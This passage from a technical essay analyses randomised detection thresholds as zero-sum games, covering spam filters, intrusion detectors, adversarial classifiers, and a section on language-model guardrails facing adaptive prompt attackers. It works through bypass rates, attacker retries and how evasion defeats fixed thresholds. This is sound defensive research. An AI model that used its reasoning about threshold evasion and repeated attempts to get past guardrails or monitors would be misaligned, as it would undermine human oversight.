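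When Vorobeychik and Li add attacks to the model, the defender should still mix equally if the attacks are highly targeted, but typically shouldn't mix at all if they are indiscriminate. In their experiment on the Enron email collection, the defender switched at random between two spam classifiers that used different features. This made the classifiers harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the defender trained them on more data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

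### Savings on a real intrusion detector

Lisý and colleagues provide the best measurements of what randomising saves, using ROC curves from a working network intrusion detector. As in their password-guessing example, attackers choose how strong to make their attack, and stronger attacks earn more but get past fewer thresholds. The game isn't zero-sum, because detected attackers also incur a penalty that the defender doesn't receive.

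Randomising works here by making weaker attacks more attractive. Suppose an undetected attacker gains 10 from guessing fast and 4 from guessing slowly, and a detected one loses 2. Slow guessing gets past both of the defender's thresholds, while fast guessing gets past only the lenient one. If the defender uses the strict threshold with probability s, fast guessing gains

10(1 − s) − 2s = 10 − 12s

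on average. At s = 1/2 this equals the 4 from guessing slowly, so a defender who uses the strict threshold slightly more than half the time makes attackers slow down. If detection cost them 20 instead of 2, slightly more than a fifth of the time would be enough. The researchers found the same pattern in their own calculations: the larger the penalty, the less often the defender needed the second threshold. With a penalty of 5, a defender who used the strictest threshold often enough could persuade attackers to give up altogether.

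For their main results, Lisý and colleagues set the attacker's reward at up to 10 and the penalty at 2, and assumed equal numbers of adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. They then compared the best mixture with the best fixed threshold on 34 ROC curves:

| Solution | Smallest saving | Average saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender announces the policy first (Stackelberg) | 5% | 15% | 20% |
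| Both sides choose at once (Nash) | 0.5% | 9% | 14% |

The defender saves less in the Nash solution mainly because attackers randomise too, spreading their attacks almost evenly over the thresholds that the defender uses. In the Stackelberg solution, attackers all choose the weakest attack that the defender's policy calls for. A defender doesn't need many thresholds to benefit, since two gave a substantial saving on a network scan detector.

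For the two detectors described in most detail, one for password guessing and one for Skype traffic, choosing a fixed threshold that accounts for adaptive attackers was only slightly better than choosing one that ignores them. Randomising the threshold produced most of the improvement.

The researchers calculated these savings rather than observing them. They used the detector's real error rates, but chose the costs and assumed that attackers respond perfectly. They also assumed that attackers control their scores exactly, which favours randomising the threshold.

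Some of the policies would also be hard to tolerate. In one solution, the defender used a lenient threshold 54% of the time, but 13.5% of the time used one that flagged nearly 80% of innocent events. Overall, that threshold alone would flag about a tenth of innocent events. I doubt many security teams would accept this for a saving of 15%.

When a ROC curve has a dent, statisticians often fill it by randomising between the thresholds on either side, which gives a better detection rate for the same false-positive rate. Lisý and colleagues also point out that this is valid only when attacks stay the same. Adaptive attackers who face the mixture will design their attacks for one of the two outer thresholds rather than the one in the dent, so the defender's loss may be quite different.

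### Thresholds on what attackers gain

So far, the defender has chosen a threshold on a score that somebody else designed. Dritsoula and colleagues let the defender use any detection rule, and ask which rules are worth including in a mixture.

In their model, the defender sees a user's behaviour v, which includes every feature the detector can use, such as how often the user has contacted a valuable server. An attacker who behaves this way earns a reward R(v) and loses c_d if the defender flags it. The defender's loss is the attacker's net payoff plus the usual false-positive burden, here with λ = ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa, where p is the share of users who are attackers and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm.

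A detection rule can flag any set of behaviours, so 20 possible behaviours give 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rules. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender does no worse by using only rules that flag every behaviour whose reward to an attacker is at or above some threshold. There are at most 21 of these, one for each behaviour and one that flags nothing.

The proof has three steps. First, both sides' payoffs depend on the defender's mixture only through the probability that it flags each behaviour, regardless of which rule does the flagging.

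Second, in equilibrium the defender flags behaviour that is more rewarding to the attacker at least as often as behaviour that is less rewarding. Otherwise attackers would have no reason to use the less rewarding behaviour, so every alarm on it would be false and the defender would gain by no longer flagging it.

Third, a mixture of thresholds can produce any set of flagging probabilities that rises with the reward. Suppose three behaviours have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the defender wants to flag them 0%, 30% and 70% of the time. The defender can set the threshold at 2 with probability 0.3, set it at 3 with probability 0.4, and flag nothing the rest of the time.

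The defender chooses the threshold probabilities to make attackers indifferent between behaviours. If one behaviour earns an attacker 1 unit more than another, the defender's probability of flagging it must be 1/c_d higher, where c_d is the penalty for being flagged, so that the expected penalty cancels the extra reward. The probability of each threshold is therefore proportional to the increase in reward at that point.

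Attackers' behaviour follows from making the defender indifferent. Flagging v gains the defender c_d for each attacker who uses it, and costs c_fa for each innocent user who does. If innocent users choose v with probability P(v), the two balance when attackers choose it with probability

((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P(v).

Attackers imitate innocent users, but only within the range of behaviour that rewards attackers most. Flagging behaviour that is common among innocent users causes many false alarms, so attackers can use it often without making it worthwhile for the defender to flag it every time.

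In one of the researchers' numerical examples, a user can access a server up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. Innocent users' access counts follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. With p = 0.2, c_fa = 140 and c_d = 120, attackers use each behaviour in the interior of their range about 4.7 times as often as innocent users do. The attackers' probabilities must add up to 1, so their range can cover only about the top fifth of innocent behaviour, which begins at 23 accesses. The defender never flags anyone with 23 accesses or fewer, and the chance of a flag then rises by 1/120 with each further access.

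Even at 100 accesses, the defender flags only 77/120, or 64%, of users. Flagging all of them would add few false alarms but also catch few more attackers, because both innocent users and attackers almost never access the server so often. The expected penalty of 77 leaves an attacker who makes 100 accesses with 100 − 77 = 23, the same as they would get from 23 accesses with no risk of a flag.

The results depend on attackers keeping their reward even when the defender flags them, so the model doesn't fit spam. That assumption is reasonable for a malicious app that makes money before an app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues also assume that every detected attacker loses the same amount. A tax inspector who fines people in proportion to what they hid would need to rank behaviours differently, using both the reward and the fine.

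### Unknown attackers and limited resources

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removes both restrictions. Detected and undetected attacks can have any payoffs, so the model can describe spam. There can also be several types of attacker, and the defender knows how likely each type is but not which one is present. Each type's gain is still the defender's loss, apart from false alarms, so the game remains equivalent to a zero-sum one.

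The defender's policy now needs just one number for each type of attacker, the most that this type should be able to gain. Suppose an attack is worth 10 if the defender misses it and −2 if the defender flags it, and the defender wants to limit the attacker's average gain to 4. The defender then has to flag it at least

(10 − 4)/(10 + 2) = 1/2

of the time, the same figure as for fast password guessing. If several types could have sent the same input, the defender uses the highest of the probabilities that they require. There is no reason to go higher, because that would only add false alarms. To carry out the policy, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each input and flags the input if its required probability is at least that number. This is another random threshold, but on the required probability instead of on the detector's score.

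The small number of parameters matters because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible inputs. Roussillon and Loiseau prove error limits for their training method that don't depend on the number of possible inputs, and the defender doesn't need to know the distribution of innocent inputs beforehand. They illustrate the method with a game built from a public dataset of credit card fraud. The defender still needs to know the smallest and largest amounts that each type of attacker could gain, which may be hard to estimate for attackers whom nobody has caught.

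Operational limits, such as the number of alarms a team can review, also complicate the problem. In *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), the defender first uses machine learning to infer what attackers prefer, then chooses randomised decisions that account for evasion and stay within those limits. A linear program can find these decisions, but it is far too large to solve directly.

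The researchers shrink the program in two ways. They describe the decision rule as a combination of parity functions, each of which records whether an input has an odd or even number of chosen features. A few of these can replace a huge table of separate decisions. They also add constraints one at a time, computing the attackers' best response to the current policy and adding a constraint for it, which is similar to the attackers' half of the double-oracle method. A defender with one score and a few dozen thresholds needs neither technique and can just add a capacity limit to the small linear program.

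### Can a fixed detector do as well?

Studies of attacks on image classifiers appear to reach opposite conclusions about randomising. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that in their game a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, their randomised classifier had 55% accuracy under a strong adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, a common defence. But *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that later work found existing methods of this kind to be more vulnerable than their designers first claimed, so I give more weight to the theorem than to the 13-point gain in accuracy.

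*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any randomised classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. In the paper's model, attackers can move each input up to a fixed distance without penalty, and they know everything about the classifier except the random draw.

For any randomised detector, there is a fixed rule that does at least as well. Let π(x) be the probability that the randomised detector flags input x. Attackers move each attack to the point within reach where π is lowest. For each u between 0 and 1, consider the fixed rule "flag x if π(x) is at least u". The point with the lowest π is also the best attack against each of these rules. If the defender drew u uniformly at random, each input would be flagged with the same probability as under the original detector.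 The original detector's error is therefore an average of the fixed rules' errors, and at least one fixed rule must do as well as the average.

When the detector mixes thresholds on a single score, these fixed rules are also thresholds on that score, so a single threshold would be as good as any mixture. This seems to contradict the message filter's payoff matrix.

The two results differ in how much the attacker loses by altering an input. If lowering the score loses the attacker nothing, "score as low as possible" is the best strategy at every threshold, so the rows don't cross and the condition at the start of this section rules out any gain from mixing. In the message filter, a disguise lowers the score but spoils 60% of attacks, and in Lisý and colleagues' model, a lower score means guessing fewer passwords. Attackers in these models would like to know the threshold so that they give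 up no more than necessary, and randomising hides it from them. The attackers in Pinot and colleagues' proof are also penalised for altering inputs.

A defender who has two ready-made detectors and can't build a third may also gain by switching between them at random. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points in which every linear classifier (one with a straight boundary) has an error of at least 1/3 under attack. Choosing between two such classifiers at random reduces the error to 1/4. Each classifier is vulnerable on some inputs, but no single alteration fools both, so the attacker has to guess, as in matching pennies. A suitable deterministic classifier would do at least as well as the mixture, but its boundary wouldn't be straight.

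Two thresholds on one score never create this kind of guessing game by themselves, because any message that scores below the strict threshold also scores below the medium one. The attacker can evade both with the same alteration, so the defender gains from randomising only through what the attacker gives up by making that alteration.

The theorem also applies only to two labels. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) finds that with more than two labels, randomising can reduce the lowest achievable error. A detector that either flags an input or doesn't has two labels, so this result matters more for systems that sort inputs into several categories.

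### The cost to innocent users

With the one-third mixture, the filter always flags 2% of innocent messages and flags another 10% a third of the time, so the same newsletter might reach one subscriber and not another. People tend to resent this more than a strict rule, and appeals are hard to handle when someone's payment failed because of a random draw.

We can include this objection in the payoff matrix by counting a random false alarm as worse than a predictable one. The mixture flags 3.3% of innocent messages at random, which adds about 0.067 to the loss when λ = 2. If each of those alarms did 75% more harm than a predictable one, the loss would rise by another 0.05 and cancel the gain from mixing. The extra harm is probably less than 75% for a spam folder that people can check, but I expect it to be more for frozen bank accounts.

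*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that in critical decisions a classifier should always give the same input the same label. It proposes drawing the random choices once, in advance, and taking a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. With enough classifiers, the vote performs nearly as well against attacks as the theory predicts for the randomised original.

For thresholds, though, this remedy removes the benefit of randomising. A majority vote among many thresholds is the same as using the median threshold, because it flags a message when more than half of them would. Two thirds of the filter's draws are medium, so the vote would almost certainly amount to always using medium, and the loss would go back to 0.45.

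A better way to get consistency is to compute the threshold from the message itself with a secret key. Identical messages then always get the same threshold, but attackers without the key can't predict it. Anyone with the key can also recompute the threshold to audit an old decision. Without a key, the filter has to record the threshold it used for every message, or nobody will be able to tell an unlucky draw from a fault. To test the filter, the defender can measure the bypass rate at each threshold separately, then calculate the mixture's average exactly from those rates.

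Whether randomising is worthwhile also depends on what a flag does. Using the strict threshold a third of the time is the same as always flagging messages above the medium threshold and spot-checking a third of those between the two. Customs officers and tax inspectors have long worked this way, and most people accept that an inspector can't open every suitcase. If a flag in the middle range leads to a quick check, the defender keeps most of the advantage of being unpredictable without blocking innocent messages at random. But the checks have to happen before the message is delivered, or they will find attacks without stopping them.

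## What changes when the attacker can try again?

The payoff matrix gives each attacker one attempt. A scammer whose message goes to the spam folder can send another, and may need only one to get through. If each attempt succeeds with probability b, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − b)^k.

Under the one-third mixture, reworded and disguised attacks each succeed 29.3% of the time. An attacker who makes five attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.707⁵, or about 82%.

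This formula matters when one success gives the attacker everything they wanted, such as a password or the answer to a dangerous question. If instead each successful scam takes the same amount from a new victim, five attempts do five times the expected damage of one, and the original matrix still gives the right loss per attempt.

### Solving the game again

Retries help some attacks more than others, so the defender has to recompute every cell. Five attempts raise a bypass rate of 6% to 27%, one of 41% to 93%, and one of 80% to nearly 100%. Suppose that only the first success does harm and that the filter uses one threshold for all the messages from an account. With the same false-positive burdens as before, the matrix becomes:

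| Defender's loss, five attempts | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Reworded | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Disguised | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Medium is still the minimax threshold, but its worst-case loss has risen from 0.45 to 0.97. The worst-case loss would be 1 with the filter off, so even the best fixed threshold lowers it by only 0.03.

Attackers can also vary their strategy between attempts. Three strategies and five attempts give 21 combinations, and each needs its own row. In the solution to this larger game, the defender uses the strict threshold about 20% of the time instead of a third, and attackers reword one or two of their five messages and disguise the rest. The defender's expected loss is about 0.917, compared with 0.928 under the old mixture. Solving the game again therefore saves little here, although the loss has more than doubled.

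These losses are per attacker, so λ depends on how many innocent messages there are for each attacker. If there are as many attackers as there used to be attack messages, and each attacker now sends five, λ stays at 2. If the same number of attack messages came from a fifth as many attackers, there would be five times as many innocent messages per attacker, and λ would be 10. Every loss in the plain row would then be above 1, and the defender would do better to turn the filter off.

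### When attempts are correlated

Real attempts are rarely independent. With a fixed threshold, a filter that flags a message will also flag an exact copy of it, and slightly altered copies tend to get similar scores. Attackers also differ in skill, so someone who has failed four times is probably less skilled than average. Suppose half of the attackers succeed 58.7% of the time and the other half never do. The average bypass rate is still 29.3%, but only 49% of attackers succeed within five attempts, compared with 82% if every attempt had an independent 29.3% chance.

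Tests with one attempt per attacker can't distinguish these two cases. The defender has to let the same testers try several times and record how many succeed at least once. Attackers who learn from their failures could do better than the formula predicts.

Bhargav and colleagues also assume independence, multiplying the sensors' miss rates to find the chance that an intruder gets past all of them. Repetition helps the defender in this case, because a single detection is enough. Two sensors that each miss 20% of intruders together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but they could miss close to 20% if they fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

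### One draw per message or per account

A filter that randomises its threshold can draw a new one for each message or keep one draw for each account. For example, it might choose with equal probability between a threshold that stops everything and one that stops nothing. With one draw per account, half of the attackers get through however often they try, but with a new draw for each message, 97% get through within five attempts.

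The difference is much smaller for the message filter, where no threshold stops everything. If the defender draws a new threshold for each message, the best mixture still uses the strict threshold one third of the time, and the defender loses 0.930, compared with 0.917 for one draw per account.

However, the lower figure assumes that attackers learn nothing along the way. A strict threshold flags more messages, so each flagged attempt makes it likelier that the account has the strict threshold, and attackers can choose their next attempt accordingly. If they knew the draw from the start, the defender would lose about 0.98, which is worse than always using the medium threshold. They could also open several accounts in the hope of getting a lenient one. An advantage of 0.013 isn't worth those risks, so drawing for each message seems better unless accounts are hard to open and senders can't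 tell which messages the filter flagged. (If the filter computes the threshold from the message with a secret key, resending an exact copy gains nothing either.)

Flags also give the defender information about the account. If the filter always uses the medium threshold and closes an account after one flag, an attacker with five attempts and no second account succeeds at most 57% of the time. That is a far larger improvement than randomising provides. But false positives accumulate. At a false-positive rate of 2%, someone who sends 50 innocent messages has a 64% chance of at least one flag, if the flags are independent. Closing accounts after one flag would therefore shut out too many innocent users, so the defender needs a way to weigh evidence over time.

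### When the damage depends on the hour

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, study attacks that continue until somebody detects them. An example of a suitable detector keeps a running total of how far sensor readings depart from what it expects, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. A strict threshold shortens the delay before detection but causes more false alarms. For a fixed threshold, the defender's loss over T hours is

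(cost of a false alarm) × (false-positive rate) × T + (damage from the start of the attack until detection).

The attacker knows the threshold and chooses when to start. In the researchers' example, the attacker tampers with pressure sensors in a water network, and each hour's damage is proportional to the demand for water. With a false-alarm cost of 8, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after six hours. The attacker starts at hour 9 and does 99 units of damage. False alarms add about 83 units, which implies about ten a day, and bring the defender's total loss to 181.86.

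The defender can do better by making the threshold strict when demand is high and lenient when it is low. If each change of threshold adds 10 to the defender's loss, the best schedule is very lenient until hour 11. From hour 12 to hour 15 it detects attacks within an hour, and for most of the rest of the day it allows a three-hour delay. The loss falls 24% to 138.88. The worst attack accounts for 39 of that, and false alarms and threshold changes together account for about 100. The advantage shrinks as the penalty for each change grows, and when the penalty is 45 or more, the best schedule is a fixed threshold.

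To find the schedule, Ghafouri and colleagues set a cap on the damage any attack can do, then compute the sequence of thresholds that adds the least further loss while keeping damage within that cap. They repeat this for every possible cap and choose the schedule with the lowest total loss. Unlike a random draw, this schedule doesn't need to be secret, because the calculation assumes that the attacker knows it. How much the schedule reduces losses is less certain, because the estimate comes from one simulated day and treats the average detection delay as exact.

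### A threshold on belief

A schedule ignores what the defender observes during the day. In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022), the defender watches the alerts from an intrusion-prevention system and decides when to act. The attacker decides when to start and end an intrusion. This is a stopping game, in which each player chooses when to take a limited number of actions.

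The defender has seven actions, from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside traffic. Acting when there is no intrusion costs the defender something, and so does every period in which an intrusion continues. The defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way, but maintains a belief, meaning the probability of one given all the alerts so far. Suppose this probability is 5% and the next batch of alerts is ten times as likely during an intrusion as otherwise. Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 34%, and a second such batch raises it to 84%. (The full calculation also allows for the attacker starting or stopping in the meantime.)

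Hammar and Stadler prove that, against any given attacker strategy, the defender has a best response of acting when its belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold. The threshold never falls as the defender uses up actions, so the last and most disruptive action, blocking all traffic, requires at least as much confidence as any earlier one. The proof assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. The researchers checked this assumption on measurements from an emulated company network, and it held almost without exception.

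The theorem describes a best response, but in equilibrium the defender may still need to randomise over several belief thresholds. The researchers approximate an equilibrium with a form of fictitious play. Because of the theorem, they need to learn only seven thresholds for the defender and 14 for the attacker. Learning them took about five hours for 500 rounds.

In the model, the attacker can see everything the defender sees, so the model covers insiders. But the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way depends on an assumed attacker strategy as well as on the alerts, so a defender who expects intruders to start at a different time or stay longer will compute a different probability from the same alerts. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) extends this approach to other kinds of intrusion and tests the strategies on emulated networks. This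 is better evidence than simulation alone, but it does not show how the strategies perform against real attackers.

### A guardrail that changes its own inputs

The defender can also avoid modelling the attackers. It deploys a detector, collects the inputs that arrive, retrains on them and repeats. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies this to guardrails for language models. "Performative" means the decision affects the data used to judge it, as when a new guardrail leads attackers to change their prompts.

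Let x be the current guardrail and φ(x) the best guardrail for the inputs that x attracts. The procedure replaces x with φ(x) until it reaches a guardrail x* with φ(x*) = x*, which is the best one for the inputs it attracts. Zhu and Han show that this fixed point is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium between the guardrail's designer and the people sending prompts.

Whether the procedure reaches x* depends on how strongly the guardrail affects its inputs. Suppose that changing x by some distance changes φ(x) by at most K times that distance. If K is less than 1, each round leaves at most K times the previous distance to x*. After ten rounds, at most 0.1% of the original distance remains for K = 0.5, and at most 35% for K = 0.9. If K is more than 1, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. The message filter with single thresholds doesn't meet the condition that K is less than 1, since its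 best responses switch between strict and medium forever.

The designer doesn't know the distribution of inputs, so they have to work from a sample. Zhu and Han choose the simplest classifier that handles every sampled prompt correctly with some margin. For a classifier with two adjustable numbers, their formula implies that 130 samples are enough to be 99% confident of an error rate of at most 5%. This guarantee covers inputs collected under the old guardrail, so it applies to inputs collected under the new one only once the process has settled. It also counts false alarms and missed attacks together. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, 130 random inputs will contain no attacks about 99% of the time, so the designer would have to collect attacks separately.

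The numerical example provides little evidence that the method works as a defence. It is a simulation, and the paper reports that the guardrail and the prompts stabilise but not how many attacks get through. The model of the attacker also seems to have a sign error. As printed, the attacker tries to move malicious prompts further onto the side that the guardrail classifies as malicious, which makes them easier to catch. The convergence theorem doesn't depend on this sign, but the example doesn't show that the procedure can handle evasion.

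### Learning the matrix while playing

A defender may know the possible attack strategies and thresholds but not the loss from each combination. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, study how well a player can do while still learning these losses, and give intrusion detection as one application. After each round, the player sees the opponent's choice and a noisy payoff for that combination only.

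Regret measures performance over repeated rounds. For a defender, it is the total expected loss over T rounds minus T × v, where v is the value of the game. This difference is the extra loss from not knowing the matrix at the start. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra loss per round falls towards zero.

In each round of the method, the defender estimates the loss in every cell from past results, optimistically lowers the estimates for cells with little data, and plays the solution to the resulting game. The defender then either loses no more than expected or gets data that corrects the optimistic estimates.

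Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses at random among plausible matrices, can fail badly here. O'Donoghue and colleagues construct a game with one unknown payoff and an opponent who never makes the move that would reveal it. The learner keeps guessing and loses an average of 0.25 units per round forever.

For m strategies, n thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, the regret of the optimistic method is at most

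1 + 2√(mnT ln(2mnT²)).

This holds even if attackers know the matrix and respond perfectly to the defender's current mixture. For the three-by-three message filter, the average extra loss is at most 0.28 after 10,000 attacks and 0.033 after a million. The bound takes about 415,000 attacks to fall to 0.05, equal to the whole gain from mixing, which is more than 11 years at 100 attacks a day. The method usually learns faster than its worst case, but a defender who can run test attacks should do that first.

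Knowing the structure of the game can lower the regret bound. Bhargav and colleagues estimate each sensor's detection rate instead of a separate payoff for every combination of directions and paths. With ten sensors, four directions and 50 paths, this reduces the main factor in the bound from about 7,200 to about 140.

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves a bound that grows much more slowly:

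C(A) × (ln(eT))²,

where C(A) is a constant that depends on the matrix. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, √T grows tenfold, while this expression only about doubles. The difficulty in proving it is that the opponent controls which cells the learner sees, and can leave some of them almost unexplored. Zhang's algorithm makes small adjustments after each observed move, so an opponent who favours some moves gives the learner an advantage that pays for the errors. The theorem doesn't give a useful figure for C(A), which could be large, so it doesn't show that the algorithm would beat the older method on a real filter.

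The improvement also depends on seeing what the opponent did. Zhang notes that if the learner sees only its own payoffs, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, even for some games with two choices on each side. This is a problem in detection because the defender often doesn't know that an attack took place, let alone which strategy the attacker used. Bhargav and colleagues assume that the defender learns the path the intruder took even when every sensor misses the intruder. Someone running a message filter could learn about some missed attacks from victims' complaints. To find others, reviewers would have to read unflagged messages, and if one message in 10,000 is an attack, they would have to read more than 10,000, on average, for each missed attack they found.

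All these bounds also require a fixed matrix with a known list of rows. They cover losses added up over many rounds, so they allow for early mistakes while the defender learns. That is reasonable for spam, but an optimistic defender assumes that an attack it has seldom seen will mostly fail, which is dangerous when one success could be a catastrophe.

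## What does sensitivity analysis show?

The solution for the message filter, one third strict and two thirds medium with a loss of 0.40, depends on 13 numbers: nine bypass rates, three false-positive rates and λ. Sensitivity analysis involves changing these numbers and solving the game again. λ is the best one to start with, because it depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm a false alarm does, and defenders rarely know either very well.

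### Changing the false-positive weight

With a single threshold, the defender's worst-case loss is the highest bypass rate in the column plus the false-positive burden:

strict: 0.26 + 0.12λ

medium: 0.41 + 0.02λ

lenient: 0.80 + 0.005λ

The strict threshold has the lowest loss when λ is below 1.5, the medium threshold when λ is between 1.5 and 26, and the lenient threshold when λ is above 26. Once λ passes 40, the loss is above 1 even with the lenient threshold, and the defender should turn the filter off.

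If the defender can mix thresholds, the answer changes at different points:

| λ | Defender's best policy | Attackers' strategies | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Strict | Disguised | 0.26 + 0.12λ |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | Strict 1/3, medium 2/3 | Reworded, disguised | 0.293 + 0.0533λ |
| 3.5 to 12.7 | Medium | Reworded | 0.41 + 0.02λ |
| 12.7 to 33.3 | Medium 65%, lenient 35% | Plain, reworded | 0.477 + 0.0147λ |
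| 33.3 to 40 | Lenient | Plain | 0.80 + 0.005λ |
| Above 40 | Filter off | Plain | 1 |

The number multiplying λ in the last column is the policy's average false-positive rate. It falls at every step, and would do so for any matrix. Each policy's worst-case loss is a straight line in λ whose slope is the false-positive rate, and the value of the game is the lowest of these lines. As λ increases, steeper lines rise above flatter ones, so the best policy can only become more lenient.

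What looks odd is the second row of the table. Between 0.5 and 3.5, false alarms become seven times as costly and the defender doesn't change the policy at all. The defender's mixture has to make rewording and disguising equally good for attackers, and false alarms add the same burden to both, so the share of strict stays at 1/3. The attackers' mixture has to make the two thresholds equally good for the defender, and there λ does matter, because strict flags more innocent messages than medium. If attackers reword a share r of the time, the condition is

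0.26 − 0.20r + 0.12λ = 0.31 + 0.10r + 0.02λ,

which gives r = (0.1λ − 0.05)/0.3. This share is 1/6 at λ = 1, one half at λ = 2 and 5/6 at λ = 3. As false alarms become more costly, strict becomes less attractive, and attackers have to reword more to make medium less attractive too.

At λ = 3.5 the formula reaches r = 1. Attackers can't reword more than all the time, so above that point nothing keeps the defender from preferring medium, and the policy jumps from one third strict to none. (Attackers don't know the owner's λ, so r is better read as the mixture that would hold the defender at one third than as a forecast of what spammers will do.)

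*Alignment Games* (2025) describes similar jumps in a different class of zero-sum games, which penalize players both for acting needlessly and for failing to act. When the two penalties are equal, the optimal strategies change discontinuously as parameters cross critical values.

The loss doesn't jump when the best policy does. At λ = 3.5, where the policy switches, medium alone and the one-third mixture both lose 0.48. Suppose the defender sets the mixture for λ = 2 and then learns that attacks are half as common as expected, which doubles λ to about 4. Medium alone would lose 0.49 and the old mixture 0.507, a difference of less than two attacks in a hundred. If attacks are ten times rarer than expected, λ is about 20, and the old mixture loses 1.36 while the best policy loses 0.77. The defender therefore needs to know λ only to within a factor of two or so, but a tenfold error increases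 the loss substantially.

In the sweep, the benefit of mixing also depends on λ. Mixing lowers the worst-case loss from 0.44 to 0.373 at λ = 1.5, but does not reduce it when λ is between 3.5 and 12.7.

### How far errors in the cells can move the value

If λ is right but each loss in the matrix is off by at most ε, the value of the game is also off by at most ε. This follows from two facts. First, adding the same number to every cell adds that number to the value, which *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) gives as part of a standard rule for rescaling payoffs. Second, raising some cells and lowering none can't lower the value, which Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) list among the well-known properties of zero-sum games in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*.

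If every loss in the estimated matrix is within ε of the true loss, the estimated game value v̂ is within ε of the true value v. Subtracting ε from every cell of the true matrix lowers its value to v − ε. Every cell of the estimated matrix is at least as large as the corresponding cell of this lowered matrix, so v̂ is at least v − ε. Adding ε to every cell shows in the same way that v̂ is at most v + ε. For example, if every loss is accurate to within 0.03, the value is too, however many thresholds and strategies the analysis includes.

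Usually the value moves much less than that, because most cells matter little. Suppose the loss in one cell, for strategy a and threshold t, rises by a small amount δ. Let x_a be the attackers' probability of using a and y_t the defender's probability of using t, and put hats on the same quantities in the changed game. If the defender answered the attackers' new mixture with the old policy, the loss would be at least v̂, because the new mixture guarantees attackers that much. It would also be at most v + δ x̂_a y_t, because the old policy limits the loss to v apart from the changed cell. If the attackers kept their old mixture instead, the same argument would run the other way. Together they give

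δ x_a ŷ_t ≤ v̂ − v ≤ δ x̂_a y_t.

When each side has only one optimal mixture, changing a cell by a small δ changes the value by about δ x_a y_t, the change in the cell times the probability that play lands there, because the new mixtures approach the old ones as δ shrinks. At a breakpoint, where a player has several optimal mixtures, raising the cell and lowering it by the same amount can change the value by different amounts. In *Marginal values of a stochastic game*, Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2025) trace the study of these rates of change to a 1956 paper by Mills and extend it from matrix games to games that move between states.

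In the message filter, attackers reword half the time and the defender uses medium two thirds of the time, so the cell for reworded attacks at medium has a weight of 1/3. Disguised attacks at medium have the same weight, and each of these two attacks has a weight of 1/6 at strict. The other five cells have no weight. Raising the loss from reworded attacks at medium by 0.03, from 0.45 to 0.48, should therefore raise the value of the game by about 0.01. Solving the new game gives a value of 0.409.

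The weights hold only while the support stays the same. *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback* (2026) applies the linear programming rule for checking this to games with estimated payoffs. The equations for the mixtures must still give non-negative probabilities, and no unused choice may have become better than the ones in use. The second condition gives a safety margin. Plain attacks cause an average loss of 0.313 against the defender's mixture, which is 0.087 below the value of the game. Their bypass rate at the medium threshold would have to rise from 30% to 43% before attackers had any reason to use them. The bypass rate of disguised attacks at the lenient threshold would have to fall from 35% to 18% before that threshold was worth using.

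Several cells can also depend on the same input, so an error in that input changes them all together, which varying one cell at a time would miss. In Bhargav and colleagues' intrusion game, every cell depends on the same unknown detection rate when all the sensors are identical. In the message filter, the disguised row depends on the assumption that 40% of disguised attempts still work. If the true figure is 45%, all three bypass rates in that row rise by an eighth, the game's value rises to 0.419, and the defender should use the strict threshold 21% of the time.

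### Policies are less stable than values

When that one cell rose by 0.03, the value hardly moved, but the best share of strict went from 33% to 39%. Errors in two cells can be worse:

| Loss from reworded at medium | Loss from disguised at medium | Share of strict | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.38 | 17% | 0.400 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 33% | 0.400 |
| 0.48 | 0.32 | 44% | 0.400 |

The policy depends on the difference between the two losses, so the errors that cancel in the value add up in the policy. A stable value is therefore not evidence that the policy is right.

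A somewhat wrong policy usually adds little to the worst-case loss. If the loss from reworded attacks at medium is actually 0.48 and the defender keeps using strict one third of the time, the worst-case loss is 0.42, which is 0.011 above the best possible. In general, a policy that is optimal for the estimated matrix has a true worst-case loss of at most v̂ + ε, because each row's average is wrong by at most ε. Since v̂ is at most v + ε, that loss is at most 2ε above the best possible.

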